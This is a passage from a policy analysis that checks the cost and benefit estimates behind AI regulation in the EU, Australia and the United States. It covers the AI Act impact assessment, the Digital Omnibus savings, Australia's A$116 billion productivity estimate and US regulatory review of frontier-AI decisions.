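1. They put €6,000 to €7,000 at "roughly 4–5%" of the cost of a system. (It is closer to 3.5 to 4 per cent.)
2. They applied this percentage to €65 billion, the upper estimate of EU investment in AI in 2025. The result is about €3 billion if every system had to comply.
3. They assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of systems would be high-risk, which reduced the cost to between €100 million and €500 million.
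4. They added about €100 million for outside inspectors, who would check a small share of systems at €3,000 to €7,500 each.

The share of high-risk systems matters most, because the total cost rises in proportion to it. Officials had no data on this share and acknowledged that they could not estimate the cost precisely until lawmakers settled the list of high-risk uses. They reasoned that the share should be small because the high-risk category was meant for exceptional circumstances.

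The missing oversight cost is about as large as the rest of the cost. An investment of €65 billion would pay for about 380,000 average systems. If a tenth of them were high-risk, oversight at the Commission's rates would cost €190 million to €300 million a year. Because each system would need oversight for as long as it stayed in use, the annual cost would grow as companies added new systems.

Officials also left out the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures that every provider of a high-risk system needs to control and document its work. Renda and colleagues estimated that one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to include this cost because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. That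 is plausible for a maker of medical devices, but less so for a start-up that sells recruitment software. If 700 companies had to start from nothing, they would pay €135 million to €230 million initially and €50 million a year afterwards.

### Benefits described in words

The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board checks impact assessments before officials can proceed with a proposal. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for artificial intelligence* (2021) includes the tables of costs and benefits from the draft. The cost table gives euros per application, days of audit and numbers of staff. The benefit table has four rows:

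| Benefit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Not directly quantifiable |
| More beneficial applications | Not quantifiable |

"Not quantifiable" meant impossible to calculate, and officials gave the value of avoiding a violation of fundamental rights as an example. "Not directly quantifiable" meant that a calculation would need much more data or many assumptions. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) also gives costs in euros and describes benefits in words.

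EU officials considered a voluntary label, separate laws for particular problems, rules for high-risk AI only, and rules for all AI, and scored each option with plus signs. Rules for all AI scored higher on safety and enforcement than the high-risk option, but would have cost €4 billion to €6 billion including inspections, compared with €200 million to €600 million. Officials chose the high-risk option, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI, but the numbers don't show whether the additional protection would have been worth several billion euros.

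They did not value forgone benefits either. They recognised that some products might become unprofitable, such as recruitment software that makes money only if the developer need not stop it discriminating against women. They thought the rules were very unlikely to keep the technology out of Europe, and expected greater trust to speed up adoption. To show what faster adoption could be worth, they cited a McKinsey forecast that companies quick to adopt AI would gain about 122 per cent in economic value by 2030, but they did not estimate how much the Act would speed up adoption. In the notation of the first section, they estimated *C*, the cost of compliance, but not the changes in *H* and *B*.

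The available figures would have allowed a break-even analysis. A cost of €200 million to €600 million a year is between €0.45 and €1.35 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. Ministers could then have asked whether the Act would prevent at least that much harm per person each year, net of any benefits lost. Including the costs of oversight and quality management might double the threshold, but it would still be low.

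The Board rejected the first draft in December 2020. It wanted clearer options, an explanation of how the Act would fit with planned liability rules, and better evidence on whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. It approved the second draft in March 2021 but objected that officials did "not clearly justify the presented cost levels". It also asked them to explain why their cost estimates differed from the study's. The Board did not ask in either published opinion for an estimate of the harm avoided.

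A year later, officials did quantify a benefit of proposed rules on liability for damage caused by AI. They estimated that greater legal certainty and consumer uptake would add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. They assumed that the affected part of the market would grow by 5 per cent, a figure taken from a study of six uses, including self-driving vehicles and robot lawnmowers. That study had also modelled stricter rules than those proposed. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board complained in *Impact assessment / Liability rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that it was unclear how credible and relevant such estimates were.

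The criticism was fair, but an official who read both opinions might conclude that leaving a benefit unquantified is safer. Applying the same 5 per cent to high-risk AI gives extra sales of about €160 million to €490 million. This is nearly the same as the compliance cost, because officials had put that cost at 4 to 5 per cent of the same investment. The estimate would therefore have done little to show whether the AI Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

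### How the Center for Data Innovation reached €31 billion

In July 2021 Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, published a far higher estimate in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. The center is part of ITIF, a pro-industry American think tank. Mueller put the cost at €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and expected the Act to reduce AI investment by almost 20 per cent.

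The €31 billion appears to come from two numbers in the CEPS study. In its upper forecast, EU investment in AI rises from €15 billion in 2021 to €66 billion in 2025, a total of €182 billion over the five years. Multiplying that total by the full compliance cost of 17.2 per cent gives €31.3 billion. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) reconstructed the estimate in the same way and called it grossly exaggerated.

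CEPS and the Commission had two main objections. The costly duties apply only to high-risk systems, whereas the calculation covers all AI. And the 17 per cent applies only to a company that meets none of the requirements already. Correcting for these points one at a time shows how much each matters:

| Assumption | Cost, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| All AI, full cost of 17.2% | €31.3 billion |
| 35% of AI, full cost | €11.0 billion |
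| 10% of AI, full cost | €3.1 billion |
| 10% of AI, allowing for existing practice | €2.4 billion |
| Commission's method, 5 to 15% of AI at 4 to 5% | €0.4 billion to €1.4 billion |

The first objection is decisive because, as CEPS pointed out, the Act covers only particular applications within a sector. In education, for example, it covers AI that assesses students or decides who is admitted, but not a program that plans the timetable. Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's share of high-risk systems was arbitrary, and that up to 35 per cent of the European economy was exposed because it belonged to sectors on the high-risk list. He was right that the Commission's share had little support, but even if 35 per cent were correct, the cost would be €11 billion, about a third of his total.

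The objection about existing practice is weaker. Mueller replied that if companies already did what the law required, there was less need for the law. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' good will. That is a good reason to regulate careless companies, but compliance would cost those companies more than the average.

Mueller also warned that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 per cent of its profits. He seems to have added the highest cost of setting up a quality management system to a year's maintenance. The Commission replied that the estimate came from the medical devices sector, concerned a company of 100 people, and would apply only in a "truly exceptional case". CEPS agreed that few companies would pay the whole amount, but called these "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and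 medium-sized enterprises). This part of his criticism therefore holds for a small company without such a system, but only in the first year. After that, the company would pay €71,400 a year, or about 7 per cent of the same profits.

The claim about investment is harder to assess. Tech Monitor reported the reduction as €10.9 billion, the same as the yearly compliance cost. But lost investment is not a compliance cost, since a company that abandons a project does not pay to make it comply. According to ITIF's *How much will artificial intelligence act cost Europe* (2021), the €31 billion excludes the "unquantifiable" effects of discouraging start-ups and slowing the spread of digital technology. So neither the Act's critics nor the Commission had valued the forgone benefits.

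The Commission accused Mueller of ignoring the trust and legal certainty that the Act would create. Mueller answered that there was no evidence of a "trust gap" holding back European AI. The Commission could not refute this with figures because it had not estimated the effect.

The high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026, so by the end of 2025 companies had paid only for early preparation. The €31bn estimate nevertheless stayed in use. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which appeared after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, repeats both the estimate and the 20 per cent fall in investment.

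### The Parliament's €295 billion

In 2020, the European Parliament's research service had made an even larger estimate in favour of regulation: a common EU framework for the ethics of AI and robotics could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. The GDP figure is nearly 500 times the European Commission's highest estimate of the annual cost of compliance and inspection. The Commission mentioned the research service's estimate only in a footnote to its impact assessment.

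The estimate probably belonged in a footnote. The research service estimated the gain from having common rules instead of separate national ones, while the Commission calculated its costs against a future without any national laws. Subtracting those costs from the gain would mix two baselines. The €294.9 billion also works out at about €64,000 for each additional job, close to what an average EU worker produces in a year. This suggests that most of the gain comes from more people working, and it is not obvious why common rules on ethics would create 4.6 million jobs.

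### The duties on general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI. The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, added such duties during later negotiations, so the 2021 assessment could not have covered them. They have applied since August 2025. In 2025 the Commission acknowledged that some duties had entered the law without an assessment, but it then estimated the cost of only one of them, AI literacy, which is a duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use. There appears to be no official estimate of what the Act costs a frontier developer.

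The 2021 method cannot supply the missing estimate for frontier models. Suppose a frontier model costs €500 million to develop. If compliance costs 4 to 5 per cent of development, as the Commission assumed for high-risk systems, the developer would pay €20 million to €25 million. If compliance instead costs a fixed €6,000 to €7,000 per system, the expense would be negligible. Neither figure is credible, because the study priced the documents and tests for a system about 3,000 times cheaper. A useful estimate would count only the costs the Act adds to the developer's existing safety work.

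If the Act led developers to release models later in Europe than elsewhere, the lost benefit could easily exceed the cost of compliance, even if that cost were €25 million. In the first section's illustration, holding back frontier models for three months could cost Britain up to £1.25 billion. The harm avoided could also exceed the cost of compliance if the Act's duties prevented even one serious cyberattack. The Commission has not published figures for the benefit lost to delay or the harm avoided.

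### How the Digital Omnibus saves €5 billion

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy, cybersecurity and AI. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) sets out expected savings for businesses of €1.34 billion a year, plus a one-off €1.04 billion. If the changes took effect in early 2027, total savings would reach €5.05 billion by the end of 2029.

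The staff document estimates savings of "at least" €5 billion. The European Commission's *Digital Package*, a page of questions and answers for the public, gives the figure as "up to" €5 billion and describes all of it as "one-off". The page also puts one-off savings from changes to cloud contracts alone at €1.5 billion, which is more than the staff document's total for all one-off savings.

Roughly half of the €5 billion comes from simpler rules on cookies, the files that websites use to track visitors, which would save businesses more than €800 million a year. The changes to the AI Act account for about a sixth to a quarter:

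| Change to the AI Act | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Later start for high-risk duties | 34% of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| No AI literacy duty for companies | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €223 million |
| Simpler documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Fewer entries in an EU database | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |
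| Central supervision of some AI systems | 62 officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Total | | €297 million to €433 million |

All the savings go to businesses except the last, which goes to national authorities. That item makes up about 1 per cent of the total and is the only one connected with general-purpose models, since it concerns systems built on them.

The €200 million to €600 million in the first row is the 2021 estimate of compliance and inspection costs, which officials reused unchanged. They explained that most of the Act did not apply yet, so there were no reliable calculations of actual costs. Companies had expected technical standards that would show them how to comply, but the standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. Officials therefore estimated how much more compliance would cost without standards and counted that extra cost as the saving from a delay.

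The 34 per cent comes from a survey of companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early. A fifth of respondents expected their costs to rise by more than 80 per cent, 13 per cent expected a rise of 50 to 80 per cent, and 27 per cent a rise of 20 to 50 per cent. The other 40 per cent gave no figure. Taking 80 per cent for the top group and the midpoints for the next two gives exactly 34 per cent, but only if everyone who gave no figure is counted as expecting no increase. Leaving them out would raise the average to 57 per cent. The survey had 44 responses, but the percentages fit a question that only 15 or 30 companies answered, in which case the estimate depends on figures from nine or 18 companies.

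The delay also cannot save this much every year until 2029, because the proposal limits it to 16 months for uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in products such as medical devices. Counting the savings for one year instead of three would lower the AI part of the €5 billion by €140 million to €410 million.

The largest estimated saving, from dropping the AI literacy duty, depends on a guess about what the duty costs each company. More than a third of survey respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and some put it much higher. Officials reasonably noted that large companies were overrepresented and that many firms would train their staff anyway, so they assumed an average of at most €1,000. At €200 per company, the saving would be €45 million. The saving rises with the number of companies using AI, and officials calculated that it could reach €1.24 billion if the EU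 met its target of 75 per cent of companies using AI in 2030.

One of the smaller items contains a mistake. To count the mid-sized companies that would benefit, officials started with 38,000 and said that 41 per cent used AI, a third of those developed it, and a tenth of those developers had high-risk systems. That gives about 520 companies, but the published figure is 1,250, which results from leaving out the 41 per cent. The mistake makes little difference to the savings, but the 1,250 went into the total of 8,250 additional companies that the Commission told the public would benefit.

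The Commission also announced savings of up to €150 billion a year from European business wallets, a digital tool for companies to prove their identity and exchange documents with public authorities. This is a separate proposal with little connection to AI, and the figure assumes that every company in the EU uses a wallet. Divided among the EU's 26 million small and medium-sized businesses, the savings would be more than €5,700 a year each.

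### What the delay would cost the public

Officials discussed the protection that would be lost during the delay but did not quantify it. They expected the Act's benefits for fundamental rights to come later, and weighed this against the risk that applying the rules on time would be unfeasible or extremely costly. They concluded that the delay "appears proportionate". They expected no change in safety because the list of regulated systems and the requirements would stay the same, but they did not account for the months in which the requirements would not apply.

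In the Commission's consultations, campaign groups, citizens and trade unions worried that the changes could weaken protection from the risks of AI. Consumer associations and some standards bodies also warned that delay could discourage companies from investing in compliance. The Commission defended the changes as technical and targeted, and said that many countries had not yet set up the authorities needed to enforce the Act. This is a serious argument, since a rule that nobody can explain or enforce may protect few people.

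By a rough calculation from the Commission's own numbers, a year of compliance without standards would cost about €270 million to €800 million, or 1.34 times the normal €200 million to €600 million. A year's delay avoids this whole cost, but the public also goes without a year's protection. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if that protection is worth less than the cost avoided, which is about €0.60 to €1.80 per resident. When the Commission proposed the Act, it implied that a year of protection was worth at least the normal cost. Proposing the Act and then delaying it are consistent only if the protection is worth between 1 and 1.34 times its normal cost, or if missing standards and authorities would have made it much less effective. The second explanation is more likely, but officials didn't estimate how much protection would remain.

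The procedure for relaxing the law was also lighter. In 2021 officials compared several options in a formal impact assessment, which the Scrutiny Board sent back once. In 2025 they described one set of changes to the AI Act in a staff document, a type of document the Board does not review. In 2021 they had stressed that €100 million to €500 million was a maximum and that companies would probably pay less. In 2025 they started from the same maximum and added 34 per cent to calculate what companies would save. Officials have a reason to find large savings, because these count towards the Commission's target of cutting recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion by the end of its term.

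The Parliament and the Council agreed on a text for the AI changes in May 2026. The published savings are for the Commission's original proposal, so the final law may save more or less. The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, when it could replace the 2021 estimates with what companies have spent. It would also need records of the harm high-risk systems did before and after the duties took effect to measure the protection.

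## Australia's Productivity Commission and mandatory guardrails

While the EU was preparing to delay parts of its AI law, the Australian government was still deciding whether to have one. It had proposed compulsory safety duties for high-risk AI in 2024. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, an independent government research body, recommended pausing that proposal in the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). The report also estimated that AI would add A$116 billion to the economy. The final version, published in December 2025, repeated the estimate, but the government had already moved away from the proposal.

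### What the guardrails would have required

In August 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published ten voluntary guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI. They followed international standards for risk management and included testing models, planning for risks and being open with users. A month later the department proposed making the guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings. The main change was to the tenth, which had asked organisations to consult the people affected and would instead require an assessment to certify that they had complied.

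The department also proposed treating any general-purpose model above a technical threshold as high-risk, whatever people used it for. It reasoned that such models can do so many things that nobody can foresee all the risks. It did not say what the threshold would be.

According to the Productivity Commission, the department's other main argument for the guardrails was that businesses needed clear and certain rules. The Commission cites no department estimate of how much harm the guardrails would prevent or how much they would cost.

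### How the Commission reached A$116 billion

The Productivity Commission reviewed seven studies, whose estimates of the gain in TFP over ten years ranged from 0.5 to 13 per cent. It did not average them. A simple average of the four central estimates that use this measure and period would have been about 4 per cent, or A$200 billion. Instead, the Commission took the lowest estimate, Acemoglu's, and changed two of its inputs:

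1. It kept his assumption that AI could affect 20 per cent of the economy's tasks.
2. It raised the share of those tasks where using AI would be profitable from 23 to 70 per cent. It assumed that half of adoption would involve software built for one firm, which would pay off for 50 per cent of tasks. The other half would involve ready-made products, which would pay off for 90 per cent. AI would therefore affect 20% × 70%, or 14 per cent of all tasks.
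3. It kept Acemoglu's labour saving of 21.5 per cent, but assumed that in half of cases AI would save equipment and office space as well. This raised the average saving in total cost from 11.5 to 16.4 per cent.
4. Multiplying 14 per cent by 16.4 per cent gives a TFP gain of 2.3 per cent over the decade.
5. Dividing by labour's share of income, 53 per cent, gives a gain in labour productivity of 4.3 per cent.
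6. If population and working hours stay the same, GDP also rises by 4.3 per cent. On a GDP of A$2.67 trillion, that is A$116 billion.

Changing the inputs shows which ones matter most:

| Calculation | TFP gain | Extra GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.5% | A$27 billion |
| AI profitable for 70% of exposed tasks | 1.6% | A$81 billion |
| Some capital savings too (the Commission's estimate) | 2.3% | A$116 billion |
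| The Commission's estimate, but with 40% adoption | 1.3% | A$66 billion |
| The Commission's estimate, but with the OECD's multiplier of 1.5 | 2.3% | A$92 billion |

The 70 per cent figure accounts for most of the difference from Acemoglu's estimate. The computer vision study behind his 23 per cent assumed that each firm would build its own system at 2022 prices, but it found that 88 per cent of tasks would be profitable if one system served the whole United States. Chatbots are closer to the single shared system. The Commission calculated that a subscription costs about A$40 a month, while a 1 per cent improvement in an average worker's productivity is worth A$150.

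This is a good argument that AI will be cheap enough, but firms do not always adopt a profitable technology within ten years. Only about 40 per cent of American firms were using computers and the internet ten years after these became easy to use. On the other hand, the Commission's exposure figure of 20 per cent is well below the OECD's figures, and most of the experiments behind the labour-saving estimate used older models. Overall, 2.3 per cent looks like a reasonable, fairly cautious estimate.

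The Commission called gains above 2.3 per cent "likely" after setting aside the two lowest studies, judging one too pessimistic and the other reliant on the same assumptions. Some of the remaining studies have ranges that extend well below 2.3 per cent, so "likely" is more a judgement than a result. In its media release, the Commission said AI would likely add "more than $116 billion". It therefore treated its estimate as close to a minimum, whereas British ministers had quoted the top of a range.

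The Commission's A$116 billion estimate is the extra GDP in a single year, once the whole gain has arrived. The Commission describes it as extra GDP "over the next decade", which sounds like a ten-year total. If the gain built up steadily, that total would be about A$640 billion.

### The industry's A$115 billion a year

*Australia's Generative AI opportunity* (2023), by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia, gives the best-known industry figure, A$115 billion a year. The estimate of "A$116 billion over the next decade" is also a yearly amount, although its wording suggests a ten-year total. The two figures differ mainly in timing and scope.

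| | Productivity Commission | Microsoft and the Tech Council |
|---|---|---|
| Extra output per year | A$116 billion | A$115 billion |
| Reached | after ten years | by 2030 |
| Type of AI | all | generative AI only |
| What it counts | existing work done with less labour and capital | A$80 billion from higher productivity, A$25 billion from better output, and A$10 billion from new firms and jobs |

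If the Commission's gain grew steadily from 2025, it would reach about A$58 billion in 2030, half the industry figure of A$115 billion. Most of the difference comes from the speed of adoption. InnovationAus, a news site, reported that the industry figure was for the fast scenario, and that the medium and slow scenarios gave A$75 billion and A$45 billion. The Commission's A$58 billion falls between the medium and slow scenarios.

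The Tech Council, which represents technology companies, told the New South Wales parliament in March 2024 that the report covered only generative AI and had not been peer reviewed. In July 2025, OpenAI's *AI in Australia*, a set of policy proposals, stated that AI "is forecast to contribute" A$115 billion a year by 2030. The report had given that figure for generative AI alone, and as the fastest of three scenarios rather than as a forecast.

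Uri Gal, a professor of business information systems, criticised OpenAI's claim in the University of Sydney's *Could AI really boost Australia's economy by $115 billion a year?* (2025). He called the evidence thin and pointed to OpenAI's commercial interest in Australian regulation. He noted that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for less than 5 per cent of working hours.

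Other industry figures are higher still. Information Age's *OpenAI spruiks $142b AI opportunity for Australia* reports an OpenAI-funded estimate of up to A$142 billion a year by 2030, which includes gains from building an AI industry in Australia. In *AI to drive $280 billion in growth for Australia*, Google's Australian head, Silva (2024), cited A$280 billion in 2030, a figure from research for Google's economic impact report.

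EY's *The economic upside of AI for Australia* is much closer to the Commission's estimates. It estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by 2.0 to 2.4 per cent by 2036 and GDP by A$95 billion to A$116 billion. The top of the GDP range matches the Commission's figure partly by coincidence, because EY expects GDP to rise by only 3.2 per cent but apparently measures this against a larger future economy.

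### The Commission's case for a pause

According to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*, the Australian government was preparing in August 2025 to regulate AI, possibly through a dedicated act. The Productivity Commission recommended pausing the mandatory guardrails until regulators had reviewed existing laws for gaps. It said the government should then fix any gaps with rules that apply to all technologies if possible, and use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. As a model for such rules, the Commission pointed to a 2024 law against sharing sexual images of people without their consent, which applies whether the images are real or made with AI.

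The Commission's most convincing example of duplication was medical devices. The medicines regulator had found that all ten guardrails closely resembled its existing rules, so manufacturers would have had to prove the same things twice. However, medical devices are among the most heavily regulated products, so the example is weak evidence about recruitment software or frontier models. The Commission also objected that the threshold for general-purpose models could make ChatGPT or Claude high-risk by default. In its final report, it added that the guardrails governed companies' procedures and did not directly prevent harm.

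The Productivity Commission cited studies of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, to show that regulation can hold back innovation. The studies found that investment in new technology firms fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States, and that the number of apps entering the market halved. These effects are large, but the GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data, whereas the guardrails would have covered only high-risk AI. The Commission also acknowledged that most of the evidence was short-term.

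Several companies told the inquiry that uncertainty about the guardrails was making firms hesitate. The Commission acknowledged in its interim report that it was difficult to know how much investment this had deterred. Pausing the guardrails might not help, because the accounting software firm MYOB wanted to know the timetable and who would be legally responsible, and a pause would settle neither. The Commission proposed that the government announce a strong preference for existing law, so that firms could largely rule out costly new rules.

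### Neither cost nor harm estimated

The Commission did not estimate how much of the A$116 billion the guardrails would cost or the value of the harm they might prevent, although it wanted any new law to have a net benefit. It wrote in the appendix that it had "not been able to directly estimate" the effects of AI reforms, and offered AI's total effect as a useful benchmark. In the same report, it did estimate the effect of its data and privacy proposals, at about A$13 billion a year.

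The Commission's numbers allow a rough version of the missing estimate of how much guardrails would reduce GDP. If the gain builds up steadily, AI raises annual GDP by a further A$11.6 billion each year. If the guardrails applied to a tenth of AI use and delayed it by one year, GDP would be about A$1.2 billion a year lower while the gain was building up, or roughly A$44 per resident. This is one hundredth of the headline figure. The guardrails would be worthwhile if the harm they prevented each year exceeded this loss plus the cost of compliance.

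The rule for general-purpose models could have cost much more. Ready-made products account for about A$75 billion of the A$116 billion, because the Commission assumed they would be profitable for many tasks. Many of these products are general-purpose models or rely on them. A year's delay to all of them would lower GDP by about A$7.5 billion a year. But a company could document its tests without withdrawing its chatbot for a year, so the cost could be far smaller. The cost would depend largely on the threshold, which the department had not set.

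The Commission also noted that many large companies, including Microsoft and Telstra, had told the government they already followed similar procedures. If so, the guardrails would have changed little for them beyond the certification. Most of the costs and benefits would have come from less careful firms, and the Commission had no figures for those firms.

### The objections and the Commission's answer

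Business groups generally supported a pause. Unions and child-safety groups opposed it, as did Good Ancestors and Global Shield Australia, two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks. Many objectors argued that AI was developing so quickly that the public needed dedicated legislation. ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, argued that AI systems are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply. Even ITS Australia, a transport technology body that welcomed the focus on outcomes, warned that a pause carried risks.

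The media union MEAA also objected to the benefit side. Its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025) disputed the assumption that higher productivity automatically raises real wages. The A$116 billion figure could still be right, but it estimates only how much output might grow, not who would receive the gains.

The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney proposed, as a compromise, that the government quickly review existing law while continuing to work on the guardrails. The Productivity Commission rejected this because officials would still have to design the guardrails without knowing how they fitted with other laws. It added that closing gaps in existing law would itself protect people. On legal responsibility for harm, it thought the guardrails would be unnecessary in some cases and insufficient in others.

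This argument is sound if the reviews are quick and cover the main risks. The Commission called the reviews urgent but set no deadline. By December 2025 it could list three completed reviews, covering health care, medical products and consumer law. It recommended the medicines regulator's review as a template, but the regulator had concluded in many places that more review and consultation were needed.

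The method also suits some risks better than others. A medicines regulator can judge whether its rules cover a faulty diagnostic tool, but it is less clear which regulator should review the risk that a general-purpose model helps someone build a biological weapon, or that its developers lose control of it. The Commission listed both among the possible harms, but its detailed examples concerned more familiar problems such as fraud and deepfakes.

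### The National AI Plan and what followed

In December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan and moved away from the mandatory guardrails. According to the Commission, the government reasoned that Australia already had strong laws, most of which apply to any technology. The government also announced an AI Safety Institute to monitor and test new AI systems and work with regulators.

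It is unclear how much the A$116 billion estimate influenced this decision. The estimate had been public for four months, and the plan closely matched the Commission's advice. But the government cited the quality of existing law, a reason that would apply equally if AI were worth A$20 billion.

The Commission published its final report on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. It welcomed the plan and asked the government to commit explicitly to using AI-specific rules only as a last resort.

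In September 2026 the Treasurer was still emphasising investment and adoption. An Australian Treasury article (2026) put planned data centre investment at A$150 billion by 2030, about 5 per cent of current GDP. That figure is investment spending, so it should not be added to the Commission's A$116 billion.

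## United States decisions on frontier models

US federal agencies must estimate the costs and benefits of their most important rules, and a White House office reviews the estimates before the agencies publish the rules. But many of the federal government's main decisions on frontier AI in 2025 and 2026 took other forms, including a press release, a presidential order and a letter to one company. Officials gave hardly any figures when defending these decisions. California, by contrast, estimated both costs and benefits in dollars for a set of rules on cybersecurity and automated decisions.

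### Which decisions need an analysis

The main requirement comes from Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. An agency sends each significant draft rule, with an assessment of its costs and benefits, to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office (OMB). OIRA shows the draft to other departments, questions the analysis and often asks for changes.

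"Economically significant" rules need a fuller analysis, in which the agency quantifies the effects where it can and compares alternatives. According to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a rule qualifies if it affects the economy by at least $100 million a year or materially harms jobs, the environment or public safety, among other things. President Biden doubled the figure to $200 million in a 2023 order, which President Trump revoked (EPI, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). Agencies that were historically independent of the president must now send their drafts to OIRA too, according to OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

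Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should analyze the costs and benefits of regulations. OMB (2023) replaced the 2003 version after public comment and outside peer review. Cordes (2026), one of the eight reviewers, supported a revision with some caveats in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The new version lasted little more than a year before the White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) directed OMB to bring back the 2003 version, which still applies.

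The two versions of Circular A-4 would treat a frontier rule differently. The 2023 version used a discount rate of 2 per cent, while the 2003 version uses 3 and 7 per cent. Harm of $100 million in ten years counts as $82 million at 2 per cent, $74 million at 3 per cent and $51 million at 7 per cent. A safety rule with early costs and later benefits looks worse under the 2003 rates, although they also reduce the value of any future innovation that the rule would prevent. The 2023 version recommended a global perspective, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, whereas the 2003 version focuses on effects within the United States. This difference could matter more than the discount rate for a model that people can misuse in any country.

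Executive Order 14192 also limits new regulations regardless of their benefits. An agency that proposes one must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal and offset the new costs with savings from the old ones. If a testing rule cost developers $150 million a year and prevented $2 billion of harm, the agency would still have to find $150 million of savings elsewhere. But the White House exempted regulations on national security, homeland security and foreign affairs, so officials could probably avoid the limit by presenting a frontier rule as a security measure.

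Several kinds of decision do not require the analysis. The requirement applies to agencies, so the president can issue an executive order without the analysis. It covers statements of general applicability, not instructions to a single company. A voluntary agreement imposes no legal duty, so there is no rule to analyse. Military and foreign affairs rules are also exempt, except those on exporting civilian goods. OMB reviewed the chip export rules of 2022 and 2023, according to *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

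### The export rule on chips and model weights

In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule to control the worldwide spread of advanced AI. Companies would have needed a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to many countries, and to export the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of the most advanced closed models. The rule made exceptions for trusted buyers and destinations, and most of its requirements were due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

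A passage in BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the risks and benefits of advanced models without putting a value on either. The risks are that AI could help people without expertise to develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. The benefits include better access to health care, education and food. The official record (BIS, 2025) marks the rule as significant but lists no supporting documents in its docket, where one might expect to find a separate economic analysis.

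BIS estimated the cost of protecting national security in another rule published the next day, which restricted Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. According to GAO's *Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025), BIS put the cost at $160 million to $250 million a year and warned that American carmakers might become less competitive abroad. It described the main benefit as a reduced chance of "catastrophic attack" but gave no dollar value, which is hard to estimate for national security. Readers could still consider whether that protection was worth $250 million a year, a comparison the passage on AI doesn't allow.

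Critics of the AI diffusion rule focused on the benefits it would forgo. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argued that limits on about 150 "middle-tier" countries would reduce demand for American-designed chips and encourage those countries to build their own alternatives. A forecast of exports would not be enough to estimate this loss. If the rule stopped $10 billion of sales a year and the chips would have cost $5 billion to make, the United States would lose at most $5 billion a year. The loss would be much smaller if chips were scarce and American customers bought them instead. The long-term loss from foreign competition could be larger, but is far harder to predict.

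The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department issued a press release calling the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in force, and that the press release itself counted as a rule, which the department should have sent to Congress before it took effect.

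The department told the auditors that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", and that the original rule would have seriously harmed industry. The GAO decision cites no figure for either claim. If the harm was as severe as officials believed, it would presumably have exceeded $100 million a year. Yet the BIS record shows that the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda classed the planned repeal as "Other Significant", the category below the one that needs a full analysis.

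OIRA received a final rule in February 2026, nine months after enforcement stopped (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026). BIS had said it would repeal parts of the framework and write a more streamlined one. Farber argues in *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) that the administration's agencies tend to overlook key benefits of the regulations they roll back. His criticism is general, but it fits the press release, in which the department explained why it thought the rule was harmful but did not estimate how much protection would be lost.

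### Thirty days of access before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The government would test the models' cyber abilities with classified benchmarks. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, and officials had until 1 August to design it.

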